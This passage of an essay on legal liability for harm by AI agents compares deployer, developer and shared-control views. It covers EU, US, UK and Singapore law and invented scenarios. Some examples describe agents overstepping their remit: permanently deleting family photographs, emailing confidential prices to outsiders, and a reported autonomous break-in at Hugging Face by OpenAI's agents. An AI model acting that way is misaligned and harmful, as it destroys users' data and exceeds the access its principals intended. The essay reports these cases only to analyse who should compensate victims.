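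A German court went further in June 2026, according to Schneier, when it held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check for themselves. Because Google both built and deployed the system, the ruling does not help decide whether the developer or the deployer should be liable.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned programs that acted with no human present. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program. The program lost access to outside prices, and the supply of offers dried up. The exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price available.

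That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a preset price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether when the exchange provided too little data to calculate one. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore that argument succeeds only if the other side knew of the mistake, or should have known of it and behaved unconscionably. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades at the time, so the majority of the court looked at what the programmer knew, from the writing of the program until the trades. The programmer had included the preset price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm, and had no plan to exploit anyone's error. Quoine therefore lost the breach of contract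 claim. The majority also noted that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

That last point supports the deployer view, because people who let software trade for them must generally accept the trades. But the court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's state of mind was a sensible guide to what it would do. No programmer chose the 10,000 rolls of tape in that way, and the people who trained the model work for another company. The court's attention to knowledge gained later is easier to apply to agents. If the tape supplier noticed that the wholesaler's agent kept ordering too much and went on accepting the orders, it could not use its own automated system as an excuse.

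Gilbert + Tobin describe two ways to fill the gap that *Quoine* leaves. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz would treat an AI as a "constructive agent", which can bind a company as a human agent would but has no legal personality. Another writer, Oliver, argues that a company which sets up an AI to make contracts is making an open offer on whatever terms the AI proposes. Under Oliver's approach, courts need not ask what the AI believed or intended, but it comes close to letting every agent bind its company to any terms at all. Fair results would then depend largely on an exception like article 8.

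### Can a small deployer fairly bear the risk?

A wholesaler with five employees cannot inspect the model or test more than a tiny share of the things the agent might do. The developer probably knows far more about how the agent fails. Making the wholesaler pay can seem like blaming it for something it could neither understand nor prevent.

Defenders of the deployer view reply that a company can control what an agent reaches without understanding how it chooses. Employers cannot read their employees' minds either, but they limit who may sign cheques. The wholesaler could have withheld access to outside email, or required approval for it, without knowing anything about the model. This is the best part of the reply, but it depends on the product offering such settings, and an agent with less access does less useful work.

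Insurance can replace a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium. It also protects victims, because a company that owns £200,000 can't pay a £1.5 million claim on its own. But small firms may not be able to buy suitable cover at a sensible price, since insurers may find agents hard to price while there are few records of past losses. The Senate floor analysis of AB 316 warned that public agencies using AI might face higher premiums.

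The remaining option is not to delegate. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents unprofitable. On the deployer view that is reasonable, because a use that doesn't earn enough to cover the harm it causes is probably not worth having. The argument is weaker if the agent also benefits people who pay nothing for it, since the deployer would bear all the costs but receive only part of the gain.

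The reply is least persuasive when the deployer is an ordinary person, because few customers can negotiate an agent's settings or insure against its mistakes. Schneier mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. Article 7 might well attribute that purchase to the customer, who chose to use the agent and stood to benefit, although consumer protection law could still override the result.

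A rule that the deployer must pay gives the victim no one to sue if the agent can't be traced to the person who started it. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate and question, whereas some AI agents act with no identifiable human in that role.

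## The case that the developer answers

The wholesaler could limit what its agent could access, but it could not change how the model chose its next step. If the model tends to gather more data than a task needs, only the company that trained it can correct that tendency in the model itself, and one correction helps every customer.

The developer is also better placed to notice the problem. Suppose a flaw gives each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a leak costing £1.5 million. A single wholesaler will probably never see the flaw, and its expected loss of £300 a year gives it little reason to spend money on it. A developer with 10,000 customers can expect two leaks a year, costing £3 million in total. If £1 million of retraining would halve the number of leaks, it would pay for itself within a year, but only if the developer bears the losses. Failures are harder for the developer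 to notice when customers choose zero data retention, though those customers can still report them.

Developers also earn money from autonomy, because an agent that works for hours without asking for approval is worth more to a busy company. But each approval step the developer removes is one less chance to catch a mistake. Customers might pay less for a riskier agent if they could measure the risk, but few of them can.

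California's AB 316 left open whether the developer or the deployer should pay. The European Union has made the manufacturer the main defendant, though only for some kinds of harm.

### Software as a product

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether installed or used over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells an agent under its own brand. If a company builds an agent on another company's defective model, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

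The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Agents already on sale before then stay under the old law. But the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change comes through a software update, so a major upgrade could bring an older agent under the new rules.

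A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence for software that is still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the model at any time. If an update in March makes the agent more likely to delete files, the developer is liable for the defect even if the customer signed up in January. The developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update that was necessary for safety.

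### An agent deletes the family photographs

Suppose a woman asks an agent to free up space on her home laptop. The agent finds two similarly named folders of family photographs, mistakes one for a copy of the other and permanently deletes it. The folders held different photographs, and she had no backup. Her goal was legitimate, and she had given the agent permission to delete files.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the other products likely to be used with it and any ability to learn after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability for harm just because its product can start to behave unexpectedly. Surprise is therefore a weak defence for a developer, but the woman must still prove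 a defect, so a bad choice by the agent does not automatically make the developer liable. A warning that the agent may delete files is also not enough to make an unsafe agent safe.

Courts in most US states expect the claimant in a design case to identify a reasonable alternative design, a change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. The Directive has no such requirement, but a European claimant would probably propose one too, because it helps show how much safety people could expect.

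| Alternative design | Would it have saved the photographs? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Move files to the recycle bin | Yes, until someone empties it | Frees no space, so the task fails |
| Compare the contents of files before treating them as duplicates | Yes | Takes some computing time |
| Ask before permanently deleting anything the user created | Probably, if she reads the request | Interrupts the user |
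| Delete only temporary files | Yes | May not free enough space |

Comparing the files is her best proposal because it takes little work and doesn't rely on her attention. The developer could reply that this check catches only one kind of mistake, and that nobody can list every kind. She could then propose a broader rule requiring approval or a backup before any irreversible action. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) describe a similar argument in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, made by US plaintiffs who say that a company could have designed its system to slow down, escalate or qualify its advice. A broad approval rule is a greater burden, since some agents make hundreds of tool calls on one job. The court would have to weigh that burden across everyone who uses the agent.

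One attraction of product liability, according to Lawfare, is that it concentrates on defects in the product instead of the developer's often opaque practices. The woman does not have to find out which engineer made which decision during training. She does start with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive eases it:

- Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
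- The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging required by law.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.

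The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. It would probably argue that there was no obvious malfunction, because the user had allowed the agent to delete files. The duty to disclose also covers only evidence the developer has. If it kept no record of the run, the user may have to rely on whatever remains on her laptop.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests that American claimants could also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In US law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the claimant does not have to propose a better design. The woman might argue that the model had seen too few examples of checking files before deleting them. But she would still need some standard for adequate data, which could bring back much of the argument about design.

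### US bills on AI as a product

American claimants face an earlier obstacle, because US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. In February 2026, National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* still described federal legislation to hold developers liable for certain outputs as proposed. Any such bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

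### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

The Directive also gives developers a defence if they prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time was not enough to discover the defect. A developer therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance.

Whether anyone could have discovered the defect in advance depends largely on how a court describes it. If the defect is the agent's confusion of these two folders on this laptop, perhaps nobody could have. If it is a tendency to delete files without checking for another copy, researchers already know about it. In 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, an agent destroyed the only copy of a document. The broader description seems right, since manufacturers cannot predict each accident but are expected to find kinds of failure.

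The relevant period includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating its agent therefore has to keep up with new research, and the defence weakens as researchers report more failures.

Countries may also drop the defence, subject to conditions. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. The same undiscoverable defect could therefore lead to compensation in Helsinki but not in Berlin.

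### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately.

| What a defective agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
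|---|---|
| Emails the wholesaler's negotiated prices to a competitor's consultant | No. The customers are businesses and their loss is purely financial |
| Orders 10,000 rolls of tape instead of 100 | No. The loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a freelance photographer's pictures for a client | No. The photographer used the data professionally |
| Deletes private photographs that have no backup | Yes |
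| Deletes private photographs that the owner can restore free of charge | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| Turns off a home's heating, so that the pipes freeze and flood it | Yes, as damage to property |

Even the woman with the deleted photographs might receive little, because family photographs may not be worth much money even if they are irreplaceable. The Directive covers her material losses, such as the cost of trying to recover the files, but national law decides whether she can claim for distress.

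The Directive also does not cover money lost by a personal shopping or banking agent. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

Leaks, bad orders and deleted company files are among the most obvious risks of office agents, so the Directive makes developers answer for only a small part of the harm that worries deployers. Victims can still sue under contract, negligence or data protection law, where those apply. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

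*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer is liable. The Product Liability Directive already covers an AI system that causes that kind of damage, so the comparison supports a new law less than it seems to. The case for another law depends on the losses the Directive excludes and on harm without a provable defect. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. However, the Act mainly regulates companies and does not create a general right to compensation.

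### How far countries have adopted the Directive

A directive gives people rights against companies only through national law, and EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

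Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but five days before the deadline its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In the first months, a victim's position may therefore depend on which country's law applies.

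### Liability without a defect

Suppose a developer has taken every known precaution, and its agent still causes a serious accident once in every million tasks. A court might find neither carelessness nor a defect, because no safer design existed. Some writers argue that the developer should pay anyway.

US law already has a rule of this kind for "abnormally dangerous", or ultrahazardous, activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which may throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful everyone is. The blasting company has to pay for the damage regardless of the precautions it took. If careful companies paid nothing, they would have less reason to consider whether a blast was worth the danger, or to look for precautions that courts don't yet expect.

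The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, sets two conditions:

- The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- The activity is not in common use.

The sales-report agent fails the first condition, because a leak of prices is not physical harm, and probably the second, because so many companies now use agents. The argument better fits a developer testing a model that could break into a hospital's or power company's computers. Few companies do this, and a mistake could injure people. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California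 has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues for strict liability partly because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. That admission is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that every AI product poses a highly significant risk of physical harm.

The comparison with dynamite is also weak as an argument for holding developers liable, because strict liability for blasting falls on the company that sets off the explosives. The company that made them is usually liable only if they were defective. Applied directly to agents, the rule could make the deployer liable instead of the developer. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) avoids this problem by treating both the training and the deployment of advanced models as the dangerous activity.

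Weil also proposes extra damages for smaller accidents related to disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing £1 trillion of harm, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a much smaller accident that reveals the same danger. The expected cost of the disaster is £1 million. Charging the developer an extra £1 billion if the smaller accident happened would make it face that expected cost in advance. A court would find the sum hard to defend because it depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well.

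*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls strict liability for all AI harm a "siren song". In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. Their approach seems more sensible than applying one rule to both a sales agent and a model that can attack a power grid.

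### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts some responsibility from the person using a self-driving car to the company behind it. While an authorised self-driving system is in control, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must answer to the regulator for that driving. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the system gives a proper signal to do so.

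For compensation, however, an earlier Act of 2018 has the car's insurer pay the victim first, so the victim does not have to wait for the companies to settle who was legally responsible. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

This supports the idea that responsibility should move as people lose control over individual decisions. But the regulator authorises a car to drive itself only in specified circumstances, and the car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A general office agent has no comparable standard, and the wholesaler can connect it to tools that the developer has never seen. The British model would suit an agent sold for one defined task better than one that customers can adapt to almost anything. The model is also largely untested, since the government aims to implement it fully in the second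 half of 2027.

### Permissions and open-weight models

Developers can fairly object that they did not give the agent access to the mailing list or the photographs. If that access alone caused the harm, and the agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the developer is not liable under the Directive. If a defect and a deployer's careless settings both contributed, the developer still owes an outside victim the full amount, and national law governs what the developer can recover from the deployer. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. A company that supplied only the model has a further defence if the defect came from the design of the agent built around it.

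Developers also shape deployers' choices. If an agent product offers only full access to email or none, the wholesaler cannot choose a version that drafts messages but needs approval to send them. The objection about permissions is much stronger when the developer offered a safe setting and the deployer switched it off.

The objection is different for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot see how people use the copies, correct them remotely or switch them off. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product answers for the defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer.

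An open-weight developer can still test the model before release, and it has more reason to test carefully because it cannot recall the copies. The Directive's exemption for free and open-source software also does not protect every company that publishes a model. A company that publishes one as part of its business may be liable, and a model whose licence restricts use or modification may not meet the Directive's description of such software.

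### Would developers withdraw useful products?

A developer that had to pay for every accident might raise its prices, restrict its agents or stop selling them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, replies that strict product liability need not require perfection. If a company has adequately warned people about the remaining dangers, an accident does not by itself prove a malfunction, and the law can encourage safety measures without penalising them. This argument is easier to make in the United States than under the EU Directive, which gives warnings less weight.

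Developer liability is most likely to drive out useful products when much of their benefit goes to people who do not pay for them. Suppose an agent is worth £20 to its customer and £80 to other people, and causes £30 of expected harm. Society gains £70 overall, but the customer will not pay more than £20, so a developer that must pay for all the harm will withdraw the agent. If the customer received all £100 of the benefit, the developer could raise its price to cover the harm.

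Herbosch asks whether developers and deployers should be liable at all, and finds that agents largely resemble traditional products. Many scholars, Herbosch writes, assume instead that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law. Herbosch finds that special difficulties arise mainly with very complex systems and those that bring large benefits to outsiders. These difficulties call for specific changes to existing law but don't require replacing it.

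Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to use an AI system from those who are exposed to it without knowing, such as a hospital patient. Someone who chooses an agent can sometimes compare products, limit its access or pay for a safer one. The wholesaler had some of those choices, but the customers whose prices leaked had none, so their claim to compensation from either company is stronger than the wholesaler's claim against the developer.

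## The case for dividing responsibility by control

The developer can improve the model, and the wholesaler can update its mailing list. If only one of them has to pay for the leaked prices, the other has little reason to act. The third view therefore divides responsibility by control, so that each party answers for the precautions it could have taken.

In OpenAI's 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues made an early case for dividing responsibility by control, using the example of an unwanted plane ticket that any of four parties could have prevented. They feared that in such cases the blame might fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. They proposed that society agree in advance on a baseline of good practice for each party, so that people could compare each party's conduct with it after an accident.

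The right division may depend on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that more responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, but more may fall on the company when it sells a similar agent as a consumer app. This is presumably because most patients can't check a diagnosis.

The white paper made no strong recommendations about how to structure accountability. Since then, Singapore has published guidance, the EU has written a division of duties into law, and a US senator has introduced a bill. In 2023 a deployer could plausibly require approval for everything an agent did. IMDA now considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and recommends approval at significant steps such as payments and permanent deletions. More therefore depends on the precautions companies take before the agent starts, and on who must take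 them.

### Control can move, and some of it is hidden

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and most liability stays with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to shift to the developer and the companies that integrate the agent into other systems. At level 5, the agent works with minimal human intervention, and developers and providers bear more of the liability.

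Dividing responsibility by an agent's level of autonomy is difficult because deployers often choose that level themselves. If the wholesaler turns off an approval step to save time, its agent becomes more autonomous, but that is a poor reason to move liability to the developer. A court should consider how much control the wholesaler could have kept, as well as how much it used.

Developers can also keep some control that users never see. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that favours certain retailers because they share revenue with its developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". A customer who watched every step on the screen would still not control that preference.

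### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Shavit and colleagues want accountability to reduce harm "as efficiently as possible". By the usual economic argument, this means that whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should be liable. If someone else is liable, either the harm continues or society spends more than necessary to prevent it.

In this invented example, an agent has 1,000 deployers, and each one's use of it causes an expected loss of £10,000 a year. Each deployer can halve its share of the loss with a safeguard that costs £3,000 a year. The developer can halve the loss for all deployers with a safeguard that costs £400,000 a year in total. Using both safeguards cuts the loss to a quarter. The table shows the cost of the safeguards plus the remaining loss.

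| Safeguards in use | Total with 1,000 deployers | Total with 100 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10 million | £1 million |
| Deployers' only | £3m + £5m = £8 million | £300,000 + £500,000 = £800,000 |
| Developer's only | £0.4m + £5m = £5.4 million | £400,000 + £500,000 = £900,000 |
| Both | £3.4m + £2.5m = £5.9 million | £700,000 + £250,000 = £950,000 |

With 1,000 deployers, the developer's safeguard costs only £400 per deployer, so the developer should be liable. If the deployers were liable instead, each would spend £3,000 to avoid £5,000 of harm, and society would be £2.6 million a year worse off.

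The answer is reversed if the agent has only 100 deployers and nothing else changes, because the developer's safeguard then costs £4,000 per deployer and the deployers can do the job for less. The two costs are equal at about 133 deployers. This suggests that the developer of a mass-market agent should bear more liability than a company that builds a custom one for a few clients.

Sometimes both sides should act. If the deployers' safeguard cost £2,000 instead of £3,000, using both safeguards would reduce the total for 1,000 deployers to £4.9 million, the lowest of any option.

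A better rule than splitting every loss equally is to divide the duties between the two sides and make a party that neglects its duty face the full cost of the harm that results. Negligence law works roughly like this. Under an equal split with 100 deployers, each deployer would bear £5,000 a year and could save £2,500 of it by spending £3,000, so it would not spend the money. The developer would bear £500,000 and could save £250,000 by spending £400,000, so it would not spend the money either.

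Courts rarely know what it would have cost each party to prevent a harm, and the party that could have prevented it most cheaply depends on the type of failure. The wholesaler could have corrected its mailing list in a few minutes, but it could not have retrained the model. Always holding the same party responsible will therefore be wrong in some cases, but identifying the right party requires evidence of what failed.

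### Duties in Singapore, the EU and a US bill

Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in January 2026 and revised in May, is guidance for companies. Both versions hold the deployer accountable and divide the work inside the company. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach, product teams build and test the agents, security teams set basic protections, and users follow the company's policies and report faults.

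IMDA describes how the accountancy firm PwC divides responsibility in Singapore for an agent system that drafts internal reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate. A risk team advises on access rights, an in-house AI team builds and monitors the system, and staff must check a draft before they use it. A similar division at the wholesaler would have made someone responsible for asking whether a sales-report agent needed an outside mailing list.

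IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts with outside suppliers. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its detailed division of duties between providers and deployers covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online edition of that part of the Act, lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk, it must report this and suspend use of the system. Two further duties are expressly limited to what the deployer controls. It must ensure that input data under its control is relevant and representative, and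 keep logs under its control for at least six months.

A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the wholesaler sets a general office agent to rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must still help by supplying technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one. That exception fits the control view badly, because the original provider still knows the most about how its model fails.

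Article 25 is also hard to apply to chained goals. If the wholesaler asks its agent to arrange interviews and the agent starts ranking the applicants unasked, it is unclear whether the wholesaler has changed the agent's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

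None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, that regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

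In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that same day that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers agents that act for consumers. The Regulatory Review explains that such an agent would need the user's documented authorisation, which would be limited in scope and could be withdrawn, and would have to record its actions.

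The bill grew out of a June draft that would require platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users to give agents access on fair terms, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. These platforms are in a similar position to the airline in OpenAI's example. But a platform that must admit other companies' agents is less able to protect itself by keeping them out, which weakens the case for making it pay for what they do.

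Rules about authorisation and access help to show who allowed what, but they do not determine who compensates a victim. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley used a hearing on 30 September to promote a planned bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents.

### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can rearrange among themselves how the law divides responsibility. Suppose the law makes the 1,000 deployers liable. Each spends £3,000 on its own safeguard and still expects to pay £5,000 in compensation. The developer could offer to install its cheaper safeguard instead, for an extra £1,000 a year per customer. Each deployer's total would fall from £8,000 to £6,000, and the developer would collect £1 million for something that costs it £400,000. The companies would then use the cheapest safeguard even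 though the law had made the wrong party liable, provided the deployers could tell that it worked.

Contracts can also move the loss away from the party that could have prevented it. Interface warns that deployers often carry an unjust share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. Suppose the wholesaler pays £12,000 a year for its agent, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a flaw in the model causes a £1.5 million leak, the wholesaler can recover only £12,000, and the developer loses most of its financial reason to fix the flaw. The AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend fairer template terms for some supply contracts, but companies would be free to ignore them.

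The European Law Institute, working with UNCITRAL, is preparing model contract terms for businesses whose agents trade with each other. The working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), starts from the rule that a company bears the legal effects of what its own system does, then offers several exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". The institute has not yet approved the draft.

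The choice of definition can decide a case. Suppose a contract lets the wholesaler's agent order up to 20,000 rolls of tape at a time. The wholesaler has limited the agent to 500, but it orders 10,000.

- If "unexpected" means outside the limits in the contract, the wholesaler must honour the order.
- If it means outside the limits that the user set in accordance with the contract, the wholesaler can escape.
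- If it means something the parties could not reasonably have expected, the result depends on past orders and on how often such agents make mistakes.

The draft also offers a choice of consequences. One version releases the wholesaler automatically, and another releases it only if it gives prompt notice. A third lets the wholesaler choose whether to accept the unexpected order, so it could keep the tape if the price had risen and refuse it if the price had fallen. The most cautious version lets the wholesaler object but leaves the result to an agreement between the two companies.

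Unlike article 8 of the UN model law, several of the draft's options release the wholesaler even if the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. The supplier could therefore lose a sale that looked normal, but it would know the risk in advance and might accept it in return for a higher price.

These terms bind only the companies that sign them. The wholesaler and the developer can agree which of them ultimately bears the cost of the leaked prices, but they cannot waive the customers' claims.

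### When one company's agent picks another's

Shavit and colleagues left open how companies that share a role should divide its duties. That question becomes harder when agents choose other agents. In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan described a case in which company X's agent hands part of a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent. The harm comes from how the three agents interact. No person chose the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

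In an invented example, a restaurant asks X's agent to find a dessert that is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. X's agent picks Y's agent to search suppliers, and asks it for desserts with no nuts among the ingredients. Y's agent finds an Italian cake and sends the ingredients list to Z's agent, which translates it accurately. But the label carries a separate warning about traces of nuts, which Y's agent did not send because nobody had told it about the allergy. The restaurant serves the cake and the guest becomes seriously ill.

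The guest's simplest claim is against the restaurant, which should have read the label. The harder problem is what the restaurant can recover from the three companies, or what the guest can recover from them if the restaurant can't pay. Srinivasan identifies three sets of rules that fit the case badly.

When a carmaker buys brakes from a supplier, product liability law on component parts treats the carmaker as the assembler. The supplier is generally liable only if the brakes themselves were defective or it helped design them into the car. Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes somebody selected fixed parts beforehand, whereas X never specified Y's agent. Still, X designed an agent that could choose its own partners, and X could have limited it to an approved list, so treating X as the assembler is more reasonable than it first seems.

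An employer's liability depends on who authorised the work, and here the authority passes through two companies' software without any person approving it. The law usually makes employers answer for employees but not for independent contractors, and it is hard to say which Y's agent resembles. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but Srinivasan notes that it does not specify which of several companies loses that defence. X clearly cannot blame the autonomy of its own agent. It is uncertain whether X also "used" Y's agent when X's own agent made the choice.

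Courts can hold several parties liable as joint wrongdoers for one injury, but the injured person has to show how each party contributed. That requires a record of what the agents passed to one another at each handoff, and most systems do not keep one. Srinivasan wants regulators to require such records, along with a way to trace each agent to its developer.

Srinivasan lists three rules that legislators could adopt. Suppose the guest's loss is £300,000, and a court with full records would put 50% of the fault on X, 30% on Y and 20% on Z.

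| Rule | All three companies can pay | Z is bankrupt | There are no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability: each wrongdoer owes the whole sum | The guest collects £300,000 from any of them, and they settle the shares later | The guest still collects £300,000, and X and Y absorb Z's £60,000 | The guest must still prove a case against at least one company |
| Proportional fault: each owes only its share | £150,000 from X, £90,000 from Y and £60,000 from Z | The guest loses £60,000 | The court has no sound basis for the percentages |
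| Presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent | X owes £300,000 unless it shows that others were responsible | X pays, and may be unable to recover Z's share | X pays, because it cannot rebut the presumption |

The last row assumes a strong version of the presumption, in which X owes the full amount at first.

Proportional fault protects the guest least, though it sounds closest to dividing responsibility by control. The guest bears the risk that Z goes bankrupt, despite having no say in choosing Z. Joint and several liability moves that risk to the other wrongdoers. It can be harsh on a company that was only slightly at fault but has the most money, and it doesn't help a guest who cannot prove that anyone was at fault.

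The presumption deals best with missing records, because it gives X a reason to keep them and to demand them from Y and Z. X can also restrict which agents its own agent may choose. The case for the presumption is weaker if the restaurant told X's agent to use Y's agent, or if Y lied about what its agent could do. X should be able to rebut the presumption by proving either of these. If X can't pay damages, the guest also needs to be able to sue Y and Z, so it seems sensible to combine the presumption with joint and several liability for any company that the guest can prove was at fault.

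X might respond by refusing to work with other companies' agents, which would favour large companies that can supply the whole chain themselves. Some deployers already limit these connections. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default keeps the agents built into its suppliers' software within each supplier's ecosystem, because their behaviour across ecosystems may not have been thoroughly tested.

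## The case that existing law leaves a gap

The fourth view concerns harm that happens even though nobody neglected a precaution. The two earlier cases were different, because the wholesaler could have corrected its mailing list and company X could have told company Y's agent about the nut allergy.

In another invented case, the wholesaler limits its agent's email, keeps its lists up to date and tests the agent for months. The agent looks up competitors' prices on the web, starting with the products most heavily discounted for the wholesaler's biggest customer, a café chain. One competitor's agent, which prepares quotes, uses the order of the searches to estimate what the café chain pays, and mentions the figure to one of the chain's rivals. The rival uses it to win a £200,000 contract from the chain.

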